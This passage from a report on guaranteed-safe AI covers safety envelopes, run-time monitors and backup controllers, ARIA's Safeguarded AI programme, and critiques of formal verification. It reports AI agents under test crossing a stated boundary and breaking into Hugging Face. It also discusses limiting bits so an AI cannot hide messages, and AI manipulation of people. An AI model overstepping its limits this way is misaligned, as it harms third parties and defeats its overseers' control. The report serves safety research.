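| Safety specification | failure set | touching the wall |
| Verifier | proof that the safe set is forward invariant | check of ḣ on the boundary |
| Run-time monitor | check that the model still fits | detecting ice on the road |
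| Backup system | backup controller | full braking |

The framework is broader than a vehicle envelope. Its specification may allow a small probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society choose that probability through public deliberation. The framework also allows parts of the world model to be learned from data.

They rank specifications from Level 0, no specification, to Level 7, which covers everything people might want in every context. By their definitions, the car's envelope is at Level 3, a hand-written rule for a limited property. Its proof would reach Level 10, the highest level for verifiers, because it is short enough for a person to read and check. Vehicle engineers could prove this much partly because the envelope covers only a limited property.

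Errors in the world model accumulate over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the probability of failure at each step is ε = 0.001, the probability of staying safe is about 90 percent over 100 steps but only 37 percent over 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it must pass the check again or move to a safe mode. This requires that a safe mode exist, just as an aircraft needs somewhere safe to circle.

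They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI system could cause a catastrophe through complicated plans only if it could predict the results, so accurate models must be possible. This reply is weak because an attacker needs to predict only one route to harm, while a safety proof has to cover every route. The accurate model might also exist only inside the AI system, in a form nobody can inspect. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn models that people can analyse formally. It cites early results on parts of the problem but presents combining those parts as a research goal.

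### What ARIA attempted and changed

The largest test of these ideas in this report is a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple directed it from its launch in 2024, and it is due to end in 2027. The original plan had three parts: tools for writing models and proofs, an AI system that could use them, and applications in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

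ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* scheduled the main machine-learning work for 2026 and 2027. ARIA had set aside £18 million for this work but cancelled it in 2025, before choosing a team, and moved the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway.

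ARIA then dropped its planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment or operations. The projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way of deploying powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the plan had relied on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, which rapid progress had ruled out. First-phase projects continue to their scheduled end. In one of them, researchers interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes.

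Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on verified gatekeepers for powerful AI has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Her plan still includes physical systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, but as a later application. It accepts barrier functions as one form of evidence.

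Software offers a precedent. In an earlier DARPA programme, formally verified components on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. According to the latest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, new teams will build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack the software. These attacks are useful because each proof covers only the threats its authors listed. ARIA has not yet announced whom it selected in its first cybersecurity call.

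ARIA changed the programme because AI was advancing quickly, not because an envelope for a power grid had failed, so the change doesn't show that such envelopes are impossible. But the programme will now produce less evidence about them than planned.

### Dickson's critique

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had proved that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but not that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes about 20 percent of the risk to software. On these figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

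He also doubts that anyone can build the necessary models or collect the data for them. In 2022, an advanced simulation of a single, very simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists at Google mapped one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes.

Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs, but sees less evidence that it will soon help with models and specifications. He expects major help only from AI that is far more capable than people, which would come too late to prevent the harms he considers most urgent. Even a correct proof about a machine doesn't show that a particular machine is the one the proof describes.

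In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but does not think this replaces the work of making general AI safe. He argues that a developer who built only verified tools could not compete with those building general systems.

### The proponents' replies

Ammann answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She mainly argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model can specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, and any proof that relies on this bound holds for every temperature below 50. Engineers do the same when they assume that a car's brakes provide at least 4 m/s² of deceleration. She argues that with such bounds, engineers don't need complete data about the starting conditions.

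This answers the objection about brain scans only where someone can find a bound that is both true and useful. A car that always allows for ice is safe but could barely drive in traffic. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the idea that useful bounds are feasible "risible", and added that run-time monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. The second claim is mistaken, because the guarantee holds only while the model fits the world, and the monitor checks whether it still does.

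Ammann also limits the claim to areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. She thereby concedes Dickson's example of a chatbot that spreads misinformation. But she argues that many narrow applications could still protect much of the infrastructure that a dangerous AI system might attack.

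Dickson had also criticised the proponents for promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe pointed out in reply that the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues needs only a bound on the probability of harm. The criticism fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, since they write that AI cannot do "what's provably impossible".

Dickson wrote in an article that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of formal rules. Omohundro replied in a comment that the known laws of physics cover all ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models grounded in them. He also said engineers should design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify existing ones. Another commenter objected that engineers usually connect fundamental physics to everyday materials through experiments and approximations specific to each use.

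Known physics helps most when it limits the machine directly, as it limits a car's braking and acceleration, and less when the harm depends on what happens inside a person. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

Ammann suggests using cryptographic authentication to verify that a proof belongs to a particular machine, but she accepts that people would also have to trust the hardware. Dickson expects this to require continuous physical inspection, which AI companies may refuse.

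### Testing four harms

The vehicle envelopes worked where five conditions held: the failure region could be described with a few measurable variables, the dynamics were known within error bounds, the sensors were timely, a backup could bring the vehicle to a lasting safe state, and people agreed about losses and false alarms. Some AI harms meet these conditions much better than others.

| Harm | Best available variable | Main missing condition | Backup action |
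|---|---|---|---|
| Physical damage by a plant or robot | temperature, pressure, speed or distance | known dynamics when people are nearby | cool, slow down or stop |
| Unauthorised action on computers | access rights and network connections | a failure region that separates harmful from permitted actions | disconnect and withdraw access |
| Help towards a biological weapon | DNA sequence sent for synthesis | known dynamics from sequence to disease | refuse to make the sequence |
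| Manipulation of people | amount of information that reaches them | an agreed failure region | end the conversation |

Any backup must act before the harm becomes irreversible. A car's stopping distance determines how late it can brake and still avoid a crash. Disconnecting an AI system, however, does not retrieve data it has already copied, and no intervention can recall a virus that has begun to spread.

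#### Physical damage

For industrial equipment, all five conditions can hold. Suppose the contents of a tank must stay below 200 °C. In the worst case they heat up by 0.5 °C per second, and emergency cooling takes 20 seconds to stop the rise, so the temperature can climb 10 °C after the cooling starts. If the sensor may be wrong by 2 °C, the monitor must act at a reading of 188 °C. Below that, an AI controller may use the heater in any way. A reaction that speeds up as it heats would need a more detailed model, but the principle is the same.

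Shutting down is not always safe. Disconnecting part of a power grid may protect the equipment but cut off a hospital. The failure set would then have to include loss of supply, and engineers would need a backup that keeps essential users connected.

An envelope is harder to write for a household robot. Dalrymple and colleagues give a specification in which the robot cleans, fetches things and ensures that "no harm comes to humans". Limits on speed and distance can prevent violent collisions if people move no faster than the designers assume, much as RSS assumes a limit on how hard the car ahead will brake. But those limits don't prevent the robot from bringing someone the wrong medicine. An envelope can therefore cover only some of the ways a robot might hurt people.

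#### Unauthorised action on computers

Safety is easier to specify for software than for a vehicle because software has a digital state and exact rules. Tegmark and Omohundro write that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. A proof that a system meets this specification still depends on the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the equipment.

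The specification also doesn't capture what the owner wants. An AI system that logs in with a stolen password has valid credentials, so it satisfies the rule. Engineers can limit which files each account may open, but an AI agent needs some access to be useful and may misuse that access.

Specifying that a program must not damage other people's computers is harder still. One commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* describes a program that triggers an unknown fault in a database server by sending it a series of ordinary requests. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover every system the program might contact. Engineers could forbid all outside connections, which is easy to state and check but would make many tasks impossible. A short list of permitted servers is a compromise, although those servers may also have faults.

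A boundary also needs reliable enforcement. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing crossed a stated boundary and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a monitor detects such an attack in time, it can disconnect the agents and revoke their access. Engineers can often restore altered files from backups, but they cannot make stolen information secret again.

#### Help towards a biological weapon

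The best place for a boundary is the DNA synthesiser, which can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and refuse any that match. Dalrymple and colleagues include machines that provably cannot make "certain pathogens" among the easier goals. This goal is much narrower than the claim Dickson attacks, that a machine can recognise every harmful sequence, and it does not cover new pathogens.

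Ammann proposes a broader test for viruses. A computer would check whether any protein encoded by the virus could help it enter a human cell, without simulating a whole body. If a virus has 30 proteins and human cells have 3,000 kinds of protein on their surfaces, the computer would check 90,000 pairs, each within a tiny patch of cell membrane. If no pair allowed entry, the virus could not infect people.

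This test is an attempt at a conservative model, and Ammann accepts that it would also reject some useful gene therapies. But each of the 90,000 predictions must be reliable, and Hatfield-Dodds says the biology needed for such guarantees would take something like a thousand years of progress. The test also covers less than the specification of Dalrymple and colleagues, which includes toxic chemicals and other harmful substances.

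An AI system might contribute only advice, long before anyone orders DNA. Advice has no comparable physical variable, so the system's developer has to rely on a learned score or refuse whole topics. A check at the synthesiser works no matter who designed the sequence, but it covers only one step and only the machines that have it.

Refusing to make a sequence is a good backup because nothing dangerous has been made yet. For viruses that spread anyway, Ammann suggests preparing antibodies against every protein that could help a virus enter cells, and refusing to make sequences for which no antibody works. She acknowledges that this is currently too difficult. Even if this worked, the antibodies would limit an outbreak but could not undo it.

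#### Manipulation of people

Manipulation fails most of the conditions. A person may change her mind because of a good argument, a false claim or flattery, and no instrument can distinguish these causes. People also disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation. As Dickson notes, even a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build a conservative model of human psychology.

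Ammann's approach limits how much information reaches the mind, so it doesn't need to model the mind. Suppose an isolated AI system solves a scheduling problem and proves that its solution is correct and the only one possible. It can only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 schedules are acceptable, its choice among them can convey up to log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Limiting the number of bits makes it hard to hide a message in the answer.

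The same limit would rule out conversation. If an AI system writes 200 words and chooses each from eight plausible ones, it can convey up to 200 × 3 = 600 bits. A small amount of information can also do great harm, since a single "yes" may ruin someone who asks whether to invest her savings. A limit on bits therefore restricts an AI system's opportunities to manipulate people, but it doesn't mark where manipulation begins.

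Ending the conversation prevents further influence, and a correction may repair some false beliefs. Neither recovers money the person has already sent or changes a vote she has already cast.

### Why capability thresholds are not envelopes

AI developers already use a different kind of boundary. Dalrymple and colleagues describe Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which classify models by how dangerous their abilities are. A model at the second level shows early signs of dangerous abilities, and one at the third substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse or can act autonomously to a limited degree. In September 2026, developers were still using such thresholds, including OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity and Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons.

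These thresholds classify a model rather than mark a boundary in the state of the world, so a model's class does not change when it opens a network connection or starts a pump. The class is like a car's top speed, which is a property of the car, and unlike the car's distance from a wall, which changes from moment to moment. A highly capable model poses no immediate danger while it is switched off, but a much weaker one can damage a plant if it controls the wrong valve.

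A developer usually tests a model's abilities before release to decide which precautions it needs, whereas an envelope determines when a monitor must intervene during use. Knowing whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is not enough to determine whether a backup could still prevent a harm.

Thresholds can still determine which systems need an envelope. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to prove that their systems are safe once the risk or capability passes a certain level. Tegmark goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI* and argues that the law should ban human-level general AI without quantitative safety bounds, just as it bans the sale of drugs without them. Such a law would make the guarantee compulsory, but developers would still need to find the variables, the model and the backup for each harm.
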